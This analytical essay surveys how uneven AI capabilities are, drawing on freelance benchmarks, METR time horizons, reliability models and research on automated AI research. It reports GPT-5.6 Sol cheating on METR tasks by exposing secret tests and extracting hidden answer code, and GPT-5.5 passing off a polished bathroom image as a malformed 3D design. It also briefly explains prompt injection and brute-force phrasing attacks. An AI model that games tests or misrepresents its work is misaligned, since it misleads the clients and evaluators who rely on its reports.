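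Some of this rise comes from better test conditions. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model up to 24 hours per project, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second AI criticised the work and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was normally $50 per project, but $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. These conditions are closer to how firms use the models, so the later scores are more informative. But comparing them with the 2025 scores exaggerates how much the models themselves have improved.

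The failures do not match what people find difficult. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the models do best at sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports, and finding and organising data. They do worst when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house that must be right from every side. Programming projects often go wrong too, although language models are famous for programming.

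The length of a project is also a poor guide to whether a model can complete it. The Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate did not fall as projects took humans longer, although it does in some narrower fields such as coding. Current models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

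In one of the July tests, GPT-5.5 had to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. It built a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on the 3D model. A client would have had more reason to worry about this than about an unfinished job, because someone who looked only at the picture might have been pleased with it.

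The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI to judge the work, but it was much too generous. It passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. To catch the fake bathroom, an evaluator has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it. Using such programs is one of the things AI agents do worst, so an AI supervisor can have the same weakness as the AI worker it supervises.

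Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could do all remote work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects in this and two similar tests are too self-contained to show that. The index leaves out conversations with clients and assignments that last for months, where an employee's memory and judgement of people would matter most.

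An em of the freelancer who did a given project should be able to do it again, so a team of ems copied from all the freelancers would score about 100 percent on this test. But one em of an architect would probably fail most of the animation and audio projects. No single person is likely to be good enough in 23 fields to complete 99 of these projects at a professional level, so Fable 5.2 may already be ahead of any individual. It is still well behind the team, which an employer in Hanson's world could easily rent.

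### Physical work

Neither the psychometric test nor the Remote Labor Index includes physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately left out motor skills and the sense of touch because they wanted to measure mental abilities. A model could therefore score 100 without being able to carry a cup of tea across a room.

People have long known that this kind of unevenness is possible. Morris and colleagues cite the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that high-level reasoning takes little computation compared with basic perception. Seeing and moving feel easy to us because they evolved over a very long time, so we tend to underestimate how hard they are.

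Some of GPT-5's lowest scores are for abilities that a robot would need. It got no points for visual reasoning, which includes working out which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase. It got 1 point out of 4 for visual working memory, which includes keeping track of where things are in a house. It also got no points for reaction time, which matters for tasks such as catching a falling plate. These results are from 2025, and a robot doesn't have to rely on a chatbot for its reflexes, so they are only indirect evidence about what robots can do.

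Direct evidence would have to come from counting how often robots finish a task without help in buildings they have never been in. A success rate from a familiar kitchen or production line could be very misleading, because it may not carry over to a new one. The harness that scored 97.1 percent on one game scored 0 percent on another, and it only had to deal with a screen. A robot in a home would also have to deal with pets, stairs and wet floors. An em would start with its original's understanding of all these, though it would still need a body it could control.

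### If one number describes a model, how can it be jagged?

Models that are better at one thing are usually better at others, which seems to be evidence against this unevenness. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that a variety of AI abilities are highly correlated with the amount of computation used in training. Epoch AI gives each model a single capability score based on its results in many tests. GPT-4 scores about 126, and Claude Fable 5 about 162.

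Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found a similar pattern in ordinary work. They collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI did more than 6,000 tasks. AI's abilities mostly rose continuously and broadly, like a rising tide. There was little sign of "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes good at a narrow group of tasks while its performance on the rest stays the same.

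Psychologists call the common element behind such correlations a *general factor*. Human test scores have one too, so it's tempting to conclude that a model with a high general score must have something like the ability profile of a clever person. This doesn't follow, as an invented example with three models and one person shows:

| | Mathematics | Puzzle games |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 2 |
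| Model B | 65 | 7 |
| Model C | 90 | 12 |
| Person | 10 | 100 |

Across the models, each extra 25 points in mathematics comes with exactly 5 extra points in puzzle games. The correlation between the two tests is therefore 1, and a single factor explains all the variation among the models. Yet every model is far better than the person at mathematics and far worse at puzzle games.

More generally, suppose that model *i* gets the following score on test *j*:

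*s*ᵢⱼ = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ*g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *g*ᵢ is the model's general ability, and *b*ⱼ is how much general ability helps on that test. The term *a*ⱼ is how easy the test is for language models as a group, and *e*ᵢⱼ is whatever is peculiar to one model on one test. A correlation compares each score with the average for the same test, so *a*ⱼ cancels out. If every model lost 30 points on some test, all the correlations would stay the same. But most of the difference between a language model's profile and a human one could lie in the *a*ⱼ terms. People would have different *a*ⱼ terms from language models, and ems would have the same ones as people.

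The rising tide is compatible with a jagged profile because models can improve evenly across tasks while remaining much better at some than at others. Mertens and colleagues also studied only text-based tasks suitable for language models, so their study could not have revealed weaknesses in plumbing or 3D modelling.

A general factor makes models more predictable. If a new model does better than its predecessors at mathematics, it will probably do better at puzzle games and freelance projects too, and the record of earlier models gives a rough idea of how much better. This is compatible with Mitchell's claim that one skill doesn't predict another in AI, because she is comparing AI with people. The results of other models are a much better guide to a model's weaknesses than employers' experience of interviewing people, which is a poor one.

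## Reliability and long tasks

A worker who does a task well once may still fail at it the next time, and longer tasks give more opportunities to fail. An employer therefore needs to know how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths, as well as what it can do at its best.

METR, a research non-profit, measures reliability on long tasks with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. The length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure.

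### Timing people and testing models

METR uses tasks that software can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that about four people typically attempt each task. METR had no usable times for 29 percent of its 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

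Each model then attempts every task several times without help. METR fits a curve to the results, giving the probability *p* that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time *t*:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The number *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which is a quarter of *h* if *β* is 1.

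A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

| Model | Year | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
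| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from a table that METR (2026) published in January and don't include a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, but in the January table it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

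Individual values are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve, so the values can't reliably show whether one model is slightly ahead of another. But they grew more than 250-fold in about three years, far more than errors of this size could produce.

### Running out of long tasks

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The task suite has too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. METR's note on its modelling assumptions (2026) reports that leaving out the publicly available tasks would reduce Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of them.

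How long a task takes people is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI and found that it hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A model's time horizon varies greatly by domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software to fields such as self-driving and computer use. In a later list of the measure's limitations, METR (2026) gives horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. These figures describe models from 2025 and are probably too low now.

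In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Longer tasks won't solve another problem, which is that models cheat. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests its program would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

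- **11.3 hours** if they count as failures, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- **71 hours** if METR discards them, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because this leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.
- **Over 270 hours** if they count as successes.

METR considers none of these measurements robust. It normally counts cheating as failure, and an employer would presumably do the same, since a program that passes its tests without working is useless. But the model might have been able to do some of these tasks without cheating, so 11.3 hours could understate its ability while still fairly describing what a customer would get.

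### How small errors add up

Most employers want better than even odds of success. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate a model's horizon at higher success rates from its 50% horizon. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggests that a model has the same chance of making a mistake that fails the task in each part that would take a human a minute, however much of the task it has already done.

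A model with a 50 percent chance of getting through a task of length *h* then has a 25 percent chance of getting through one twice as long, because it has to succeed twice in a row. In general, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and *h* is the model's half-life. The longest task the model can do with success rate *p* is *h* × log₂(1/*p*).

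| Success rate | Longest task, as a share of *h* | When *h* is 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes |

A model with a 50 percent chance of completing two days' work could be trusted to complete only 14 minutes of work with 99 percent reliability.

To have a 50 percent chance of finishing a 100-step task, a worker can fail at no more than about one step in 145. For a 99 percent chance, it can fail at no more than about one in 10,000. Reaching that level would require a half-life 69 times longer, or about six doublings. This would take three and a half years if the horizon doubles every seven months, or two years if it doubles every four.

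Ord's model also explains how an agent could manage an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one, even if the longer task is two of the shorter ones. An agent that completes Monday's work half the time will complete both Monday's and Tuesday's only a quarter of the time. Ord found that his formula fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. If the model is right, agents fail at long tasks because long tasks contain many smaller ones, and agents are not very good at recovering when one of them goes wrong.

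### Why the 80% horizon is shorter than predicted

A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5 poorly. On METR's original suite, the model's 50% horizon was 289 minutes, so a constant failure rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's estimate was only 27 minutes, which makes the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon 0.09 instead of 0.32. On the enlarged suite, the 80% horizon was apparently 42 minutes and the 50% horizon 320 minutes, a ratio of 0.13. The model failed more of the fairly short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict from its success on long ones.

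Some of this may come from the way METR fits its curve. The fit is based on the assumption that a good model almost never fails at very easy tasks, so a few such failures flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR's modelling note recalculates the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only added successes.

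Tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty, and this alone can produce a low ratio. If a model has a half-life of 100 hours on the half of tasks that suit it and one hour on the rest, it will complete 80 percent of tasks that take about 44 minutes and 50 percent of those that take 4.9 hours. The ratio of those two lengths is 0.15, although the failure rate never changes within any task. GPT-5 always completed a third of tasks and never completed another third, which suggests that real tasks do vary this much. A jagged profile would have the same effect, since a model may be good at one task and bad at another that takes a person equally long.

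Or the failure rate may fall as a task goes on, for example because the worst misunderstandings come at the start. Ord came to favour this view after seeing METR's data fitted with a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of how machines wear out. It can be written as

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

During a task, the failure rate stays constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is larger and falls if it is smaller. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord gave a *k* of about 0.6 for AI agents and withdrew his earlier hypothesis.

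He may have withdrawn it too soon. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a Weibull curve with *k* below 1 can also result from constant failure rates that differ between tasks, as in the example above. The curve is even compatible with failure rates that rise during each task. Success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot distinguish these possibilities.

Zhao addresses this by comparing two attempts at a one-hour task with one attempt at a two-hour task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, a model should be just as likely to succeed at both short attempts as at the single long one. If the failure rate falls as the task goes on, the model should be more likely to succeed at the long task, because it has to get through the riskier beginning only once.

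Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate for any model in METR's data. For the five best models in the older data, the evidence suggested a rising rate, as if errors compounded. But results from the newer data varied with how METR had obtained the human completion times. The method also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour, which nobody can check without testing the same task at several lengths.

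Fairly small changes in the statistics therefore have a large effect on the 80% horizon. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because they neglect the unusually hard tasks of each length. METR researchers replied that their method already accounts for these tasks, at least roughly. For what seems to be Opus 4.5, Moss calculates an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes for a randomly chosen task and 110 minutes for one of typical difficulty, while METR's figure is 42 minutes.

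Nobody has measured the length of task that models can complete 99 percent of the time. METR estimates that it would need around 300 very varied tasks of each length to do so, with far fewer than one in a hundred of them faulty. The 14 minutes in the table above is therefore an illustration, and it would be 50 seconds if *k* were 0.6 instead of 1.

### The human curve

People fail at long tasks too, but their success rate seems to fall more slowly. In the results that Ord took from Kwa and colleagues, people succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed 6 percent of the time at six hours and 0.4 percent at twelve. Their actual success rate at twelve hours was above 20 percent. (Ord's paper gives the constant-rate prediction for twelve hours as 6.25 percent, which is the figure for six.)

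Ord's later post puts *k* for humans at about 0.37. The next table shows what this would mean for three workers with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant failure rate | AI agents (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

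On these figures, people are worse than agents at short tasks and much better at long ones. This is probably because people notice when something has gone wrong and go back to fix it, so an early mistake doesn't ruin the rest of the task. A brain emulation would inherit this ability from the person it was copied from.

However, the human curve combines many people. If some are much better than others, they will account for most of the successes at long tasks, and the combined curve will fall slowly even if each person has a constant failure rate. Ord makes this point himself. METR also found that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, which may be why the curve shows skilled professionals failing a quarter of the short tasks.

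An em would inherit one person's curve, which could be steeper than the combined curve. But employers in Hanson's world would choose that person, and they probably wouldn't choose someone who finishes an afternoon's work only half the time. I expect the em's advantage on long tasks to come at least as much from this selection as from the shape of the human curve.

### Finished engineering and unfinished research

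METR's tasks have clear instructions and a right answer, but much long work has neither. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress towards answering the questions.

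Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew their own findings, which may have made them unsympathetic to a different approach. Still, they understood the questions far better than an ordinary reviewer would have. METR's November update found something similar. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Agents seem to have become good at carrying out long plans well before becoming good at deciding what is worth doing.

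Even on more routine work, agents often need human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful 4–8 hour agent tasks at OpenAI needed human intervention. Without it, the agents would presumably have completed fewer than half as many. Few people work for eight hours without asking for help either, so it would be useful to know how often human researchers need a colleague's advice during a day's work.

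Intervention is so common because it reduces the work lost to failures. A model with a half-life of 16 hours and a constant failure rate, left alone, completes a 16-hour task half the time, so it needs two attempts on average, or 32 hours' worth of work. If someone checks the result after every two hours' worth and has the model redo any part that failed, each part succeeds 92 percent of the time. The whole task then takes about 17 and a half hours' worth of work on average, and it always gets finished. This depends on the checker catching every failure, and a later section considers what that costs an employer.

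Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues from OpenAI's internal figures that benchmarks greatly exaggerate how long agents can work in practice. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Employees may have given the models harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's own study of Anthropic also found that researchers there mostly used models as assistants and that fully autonomous contributions mattered less, though perhaps not for long.

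### Learning on the job

METR recommends thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project would be faster, because they would know where everything is and what their colleagues had tried. An 8-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day. Employees get to know a project within a few months, but a language model that retains nothing from its work starts each day without that knowledge.

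Memory also matters within a single long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs would understand.

Learning has an even larger effect on work that repeats. Suppose a worker prepares a report on each of 250 working days, and five different mistakes can ruin it, each with a 2 percent chance per day. A worker who never learns will make about 25 of these mistakes every year, while one who never repeats a mistake after someone has pointed it out will make at most five in total. On the first day, both have about a 90 percent chance of producing a good report, so a test of new hires couldn't distinguish between them.

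A model can get some of this benefit by keeping notes. A model that reads a list of five past mistakes every morning and avoids them should do about as well as the person who learned from them. Notes work less well when the lesson is hard to write down, such as which customers mean it when they threaten to leave, or when there are so many notes that the model misses the relevant one. METR's tasks are too self-contained to show how much notes can help. None involves a manager who gives feedback along the way, so the results can't show whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project.

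An em would learn by doing the work, but its copies would have to tell each other what they had learned since being copied. Language models that keep notes can at least all read the same file.

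## Why the profile is uneven and whether it will even out

A model can learn from notes about its mistakes only if somebody puts the lesson into words. Many of its other weaknesses also depend on what material a task produces for a model to learn from. Helen Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the transcript of an October 2025 talk, suggests four sources of unevenness. Toner works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and several of her examples come from her own workplace and family.

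### Work that a computer can score

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can easily score a model's attempts. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a model can attempt the same programming task thousands of times. Toner thinks this is why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and code.

To plan a child's summer, by contrast, a parent has to fit together day camps, week-long camps and sleepaway camps, read reviews, and find out where the child's friends are going. None of this is intellectually hard, but it's difficult to decide how a training program should score the plan, because the real result comes only once, in August, and is one family's opinion. Business strategy has the same problem, and its results take years.

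Developers could have another model score the work, but that model has to distinguish good work from bad. The AI judge in the Center for AI Safety's freelance tests was too generous, and a model trained on its scores would probably have learned to make attractive bathroom pictures that don't match the plans.

### Context that nobody wrote down

A programmer can paste a whole codebase into a prompt, because it is already text. One of Toner's colleagues, who manages their research centre's finances, can't do the same with her work. She uses several awkward university portals, and the guidance is spread over many documents, some out of date. When something doesn't work, she has to know who can grant an exception and be on good enough terms with that person to get it. Toner expects that developers who built a model to do this for Georgetown would have to start again for the next institution.

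A longer prompt wouldn't help much, because nobody has written most of this down. An em of this colleague would know it all on its first day, but any other em would have to learn it as a new employee does.

### Users who want the model to fail

In a *prompt injection* attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an email, and a model that reads the text obeys them as if they came from its user. Toner contrasts a scientific team, where nobody is trying to trick the AI, with military work, where an enemy has strong reasons to try.

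Average performance is a poor guide to how a model will do against an attacker who searches for its errors. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes a model with "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, where a small change in wording can move it from one to the other. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 makes a model reveal a customer's data. A customer who asks one question will almost never trigger the leak, but an attacker who tries 10,000 phrasings at random has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that works.

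People fall for fraud too, but they become suspicious long before the ten-thousandth attempt. A model without lasting memory responds to each attempt as if it were the first. An em would have the same weakness if someone stole a copy and restarted it after every failed attempt.

### Skill that stays in the hands

Toner's husband is a chemist who builds some of his own equipment. He makes a part, finds it doesn't quite work, figures out why and makes another. When he worked in Germany, a senior scientist with perhaps 40 or 50 years of laboratory experience could in theory have advised him by video call. Giving that advice is purely cognitive work by a common definition, since someone could do it remotely. But Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI doing it well without years of tinkering.

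Presumably little of this experience is written down. Chemists publish their results, but they seldom describe how a fitting feels just before the thread strips. Some materials research avoids the problem, because robots can already mix the ingredients and measure the product. An em of the German scientist would have the experience, but might still struggle to use it on a call. One of Toner's readers taught an electronics lab over Zoom during the pandemic and found it nearly impossible.

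### More examples, worse extrapolation

Toner's four causes are features of the work, but some of the unevenness may come from how models learn. Tom Cunningham's *A Knowledge-Sharing Model of LLMs* (2025) suggests that models have seen far more examples than any person but are worse at extrapolating from them. If so, they should do better than people on common problems and worse on rare ones. Cunningham expects engineers to use chatbots heavily for Python, a programming language discussed widely online, and much less for their employer's private software.

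His unfinished note includes a simple mathematical version, in which the answer to every question depends on *p* unknown quantities. Each independent question that someone has seen answered determines one more of them. After *r* such questions, the average squared error on a new question is proportional to *p* − *r*. If *p* is 10, and a language model has learned from eight independent questions and an employee from three, their average squared errors are in the ratio 2 to 7. But if the two quantities the model hasn't learned describe how the firm's billing system works, and the employee knows both, the employee will do better on any question that is only about billing.

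This version gives the model and the employee the same ability to extrapolate, so the unevenness comes entirely from what each has seen. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks extrapolation itself is the problem. Melanie Mitchell quotes him in The Yale Review as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". She gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. The earlier questions were probably in its training data.

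GPT-4 is an old model, and memorisation can't easily explain how later models solved open problems in mathematics. Perhaps models now generalise well within mathematics, where they have practised on a vast number of scored problems, but poorly from mathematics to running a shop. A brain emulation would generalise as well as the person it was copied from.

### Learning only what the task needs

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studied networks small enough to check on every possible board of an artificial game. In each round, the network received a board with four weights placed among five slots and had to predict the category of the next board. The prediction required only the total weight in slot 1 and a memory of earlier rounds. A high total switched a hidden mode on, a low total switched it off, and a total in between left it unchanged.

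Tsiokos then tried to read the totals from the trained network's internal state with a simple statistical tool. This worked 97–98 percent of the time for slot 1 and 5–10 percent for the others. Adding up the weights is equally easy in every slot, but the network kept a readable total only where the task needed one.

The network's average error was tiny, but in the worst of the specially constructed sequences, its probabilities were about as wrong as if it had mistaken one mode for the other. Supplying the exact totals helped, but how much depended on the format. The networks misread at most two of the 24,435 boards when each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the same totals came as plain numbers, so a network can evidently have the right information and still fail to use it.

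Language models train on much more varied material, which should fill many gaps of this kind. Tsiokos has not tested whether the result holds for larger systems.

### Training as a limited budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a more general theory. In each step of training, the improvement in skill *i* is approximately

*gain*ᵢ ≈ *u* · *d*ᵢ

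where *u* is the change that training makes to the network's adjustable numbers, and *d*ᵢ is the direction of change that would improve the skill fastest. A skill whose direction is at right angles to the change gains nothing from that step. If training mostly rewards predicting the next word, skills that contribute little to this, such as keeping a long plan consistent, will improve slowly.

Shu and Wei define a skill's share of the training as the size of its gain divided by the total for all skills. They prove that lasting differences in these shares make a model uneven, and that giving one skill a bigger share of a fixed budget lowers the improvement the theory can guarantee for the rest. This trade-off is partly built into the definition, because shares always add up to one even if no skill gets worse. Shu and Wei acknowledge that skills with similar directions can improve together.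 The "rising tide" that Mertens and colleagues found in ordinary work may come from such overlaps, or just from larger budgets.

No experiments support the theory yet. It predicts that making a model bigger without broadening its training will raise its scores but leave it uneven, while adding training aimed at a neglected skill will revive that skill. Most of the proposed causes fit this prediction, because they make the right training expensive but not impossible to provide.

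### Gaps that closed quickly

In the spring of 2025, language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's second set of visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Scores rose from 3.0 percent in May 2025 to 95.0 percent in September 2026, although a developer reported the second figure itself. Stanford HAI (2026) reports in its AI Index that tests meant to stay hard for years now last only months.

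Some of the apparent evening out occurs because the tests have maximum scores. On the jaggedness index of Morris and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was more even than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it improved most at visual puzzles, where it reached 0.47 standard deviations above the human average. In mathematics it gained only 0.3, to reach 2.29, but full marks on the competition used as the test would be only 2.50. A model with full marks on both tests would have an index of 0.47, even if it were far better at mathematics than at puzzles.

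AI could also surpass people at every task while its abilities remain as uneven as ever. Ethan Mollick discusses this possibility in One Useful Thing and attributes it to the writer Tomas Pueyo. In this scenario, human ability stays about the same while AI improves at everything, until AI is better than anyone even at the tasks it does worst. Employers would then no longer find a task that people did better.

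### Reverse salients

Progress on one skill can make many others more useful. The historian Thomas Hughes noticed that electrical systems were often held up by a single technical or social problem, which he called a *reverse salient*. Mollick applies the term to AI in One Useful Thing. For over a year, models had been able to read a book and decide what to put on each slide of a presentation, but they had to make the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator good enough to draw each slide as a single picture. Presentations suddenly improved, although models had not become much better at summarising books.

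Such jumps happen because one weak step can make a model fail at most attempts at a whole job. Suppose a job has five steps, and a model succeeds at four of them 95 percent of the time and at the fifth 10 percent of the time. It completes the whole job 8 percent of the time. Making the four good steps perfect would raise this only to 10 percent, but bringing the weak step up to 95 percent would raise it to 77 percent. If the same weak step occurs in a hundred kinds of job, fixing it raises the model's success rate in all of them at once.

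In Mollick's other example, researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are large surveys of medical evidence, in two days instead of roughly 12 work-years. The system was more accurate than human reviewers, but it couldn't yet open supplementary files or email authors for unpublished data. These failures caused less than 1 percent of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them.

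AI companies look for reverse salients, the weak points that hold back a whole system, and have a strong incentive to fix them. It is therefore risky to infer from a long-standing weakness that people's jobs are safe. Progress is also hard to predict from an average score, which may hardly move when one of these weak points improves.

### Gaps that appear at the new edge

Fixing one weakness often exposes another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's programmers went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that edit entire files. Human review of the code then became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Similarly, after models improved on ARC Prize's grid puzzles, its games exposed another weakness.

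The remaining gaps may close more slowly than the one ARC-AGI-2 measured. Putting a weakness on a leaderboard requires tasks with right answers, which also give developers something to train on. The well-known gaps that have closed may therefore have been the easiest to close. Nobody has a comparable benchmark for the summer camps or the university portals.

Memory is the clearest example of slow progress, since GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing long-term memories. Training a model to learn on the job is difficult because the reward may come months after the lesson. Developers can shorten that delay by simulating some jobs at high speed, but only if they can also simulate the customers and colleagues.

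Toner accepts that AI may eventually be better than people at most or all things, and she doesn't claim that any of these gaps is permanent. Her argument that the gaps will persist applies to the period before that, when developers can multiply some abilities a hundred-thousandfold but still struggle with others. She also accepts that AI could be very disruptive during that period, long before it surpasses people at most things. She thinks forecasters who extend a smooth trend to its endpoint miss what happens along the way, including the order in which abilities arrive.

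Morris and colleagues also expect unevenness to last. They note the opposing view that a sufficiently advanced AI could improve its own learning until it had no relative weaknesses left.

### Could automated research close the rest?

AI might take over AI research. Models could then work on whatever they were still bad at, and the remaining gaps would close without anyone having to find a clever fix for each. Toner presents this as a standard reason to expect unevenness to disappear, and says its supporters may be right.

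In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The company has not reported a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, but that is weak evidence against the argument. Even if 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 35 percent faster.

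Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the feedback from better models to faster research would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. Their condition is

*r* × *e* × *k* > 1

- *r* is the return to research, the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They set it to 1, because each has roughly tripled every year.
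- *k* is how strongly a model's capabilities respond to better algorithms. They estimate it at 6.5 from Epoch AI's capability scores.
- *e* is how much one more point on Epoch's scale raises research effort.

The condition holds if *e* is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

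The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, or about 9 percent more productive per point. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms would then produce better models that lead to a further improvement of slightly under 0.6 percent, and each successive gain would be smaller.

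Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. But 9 percent is an average, and they expect later points to be worth more than earlier ones. If the first eight points had raised productivity by only 10 percent in total, the next eight would have had to raise it by about 17 percent each to reach the fourfold gain, which would be above the threshold. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

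If automated research does speed up AI progress, models might still not become more even. The feedback loop depends only on the skills that improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. These are mostly skills that a computer can score, like much of mathematics and coding. The broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy could fall further behind.

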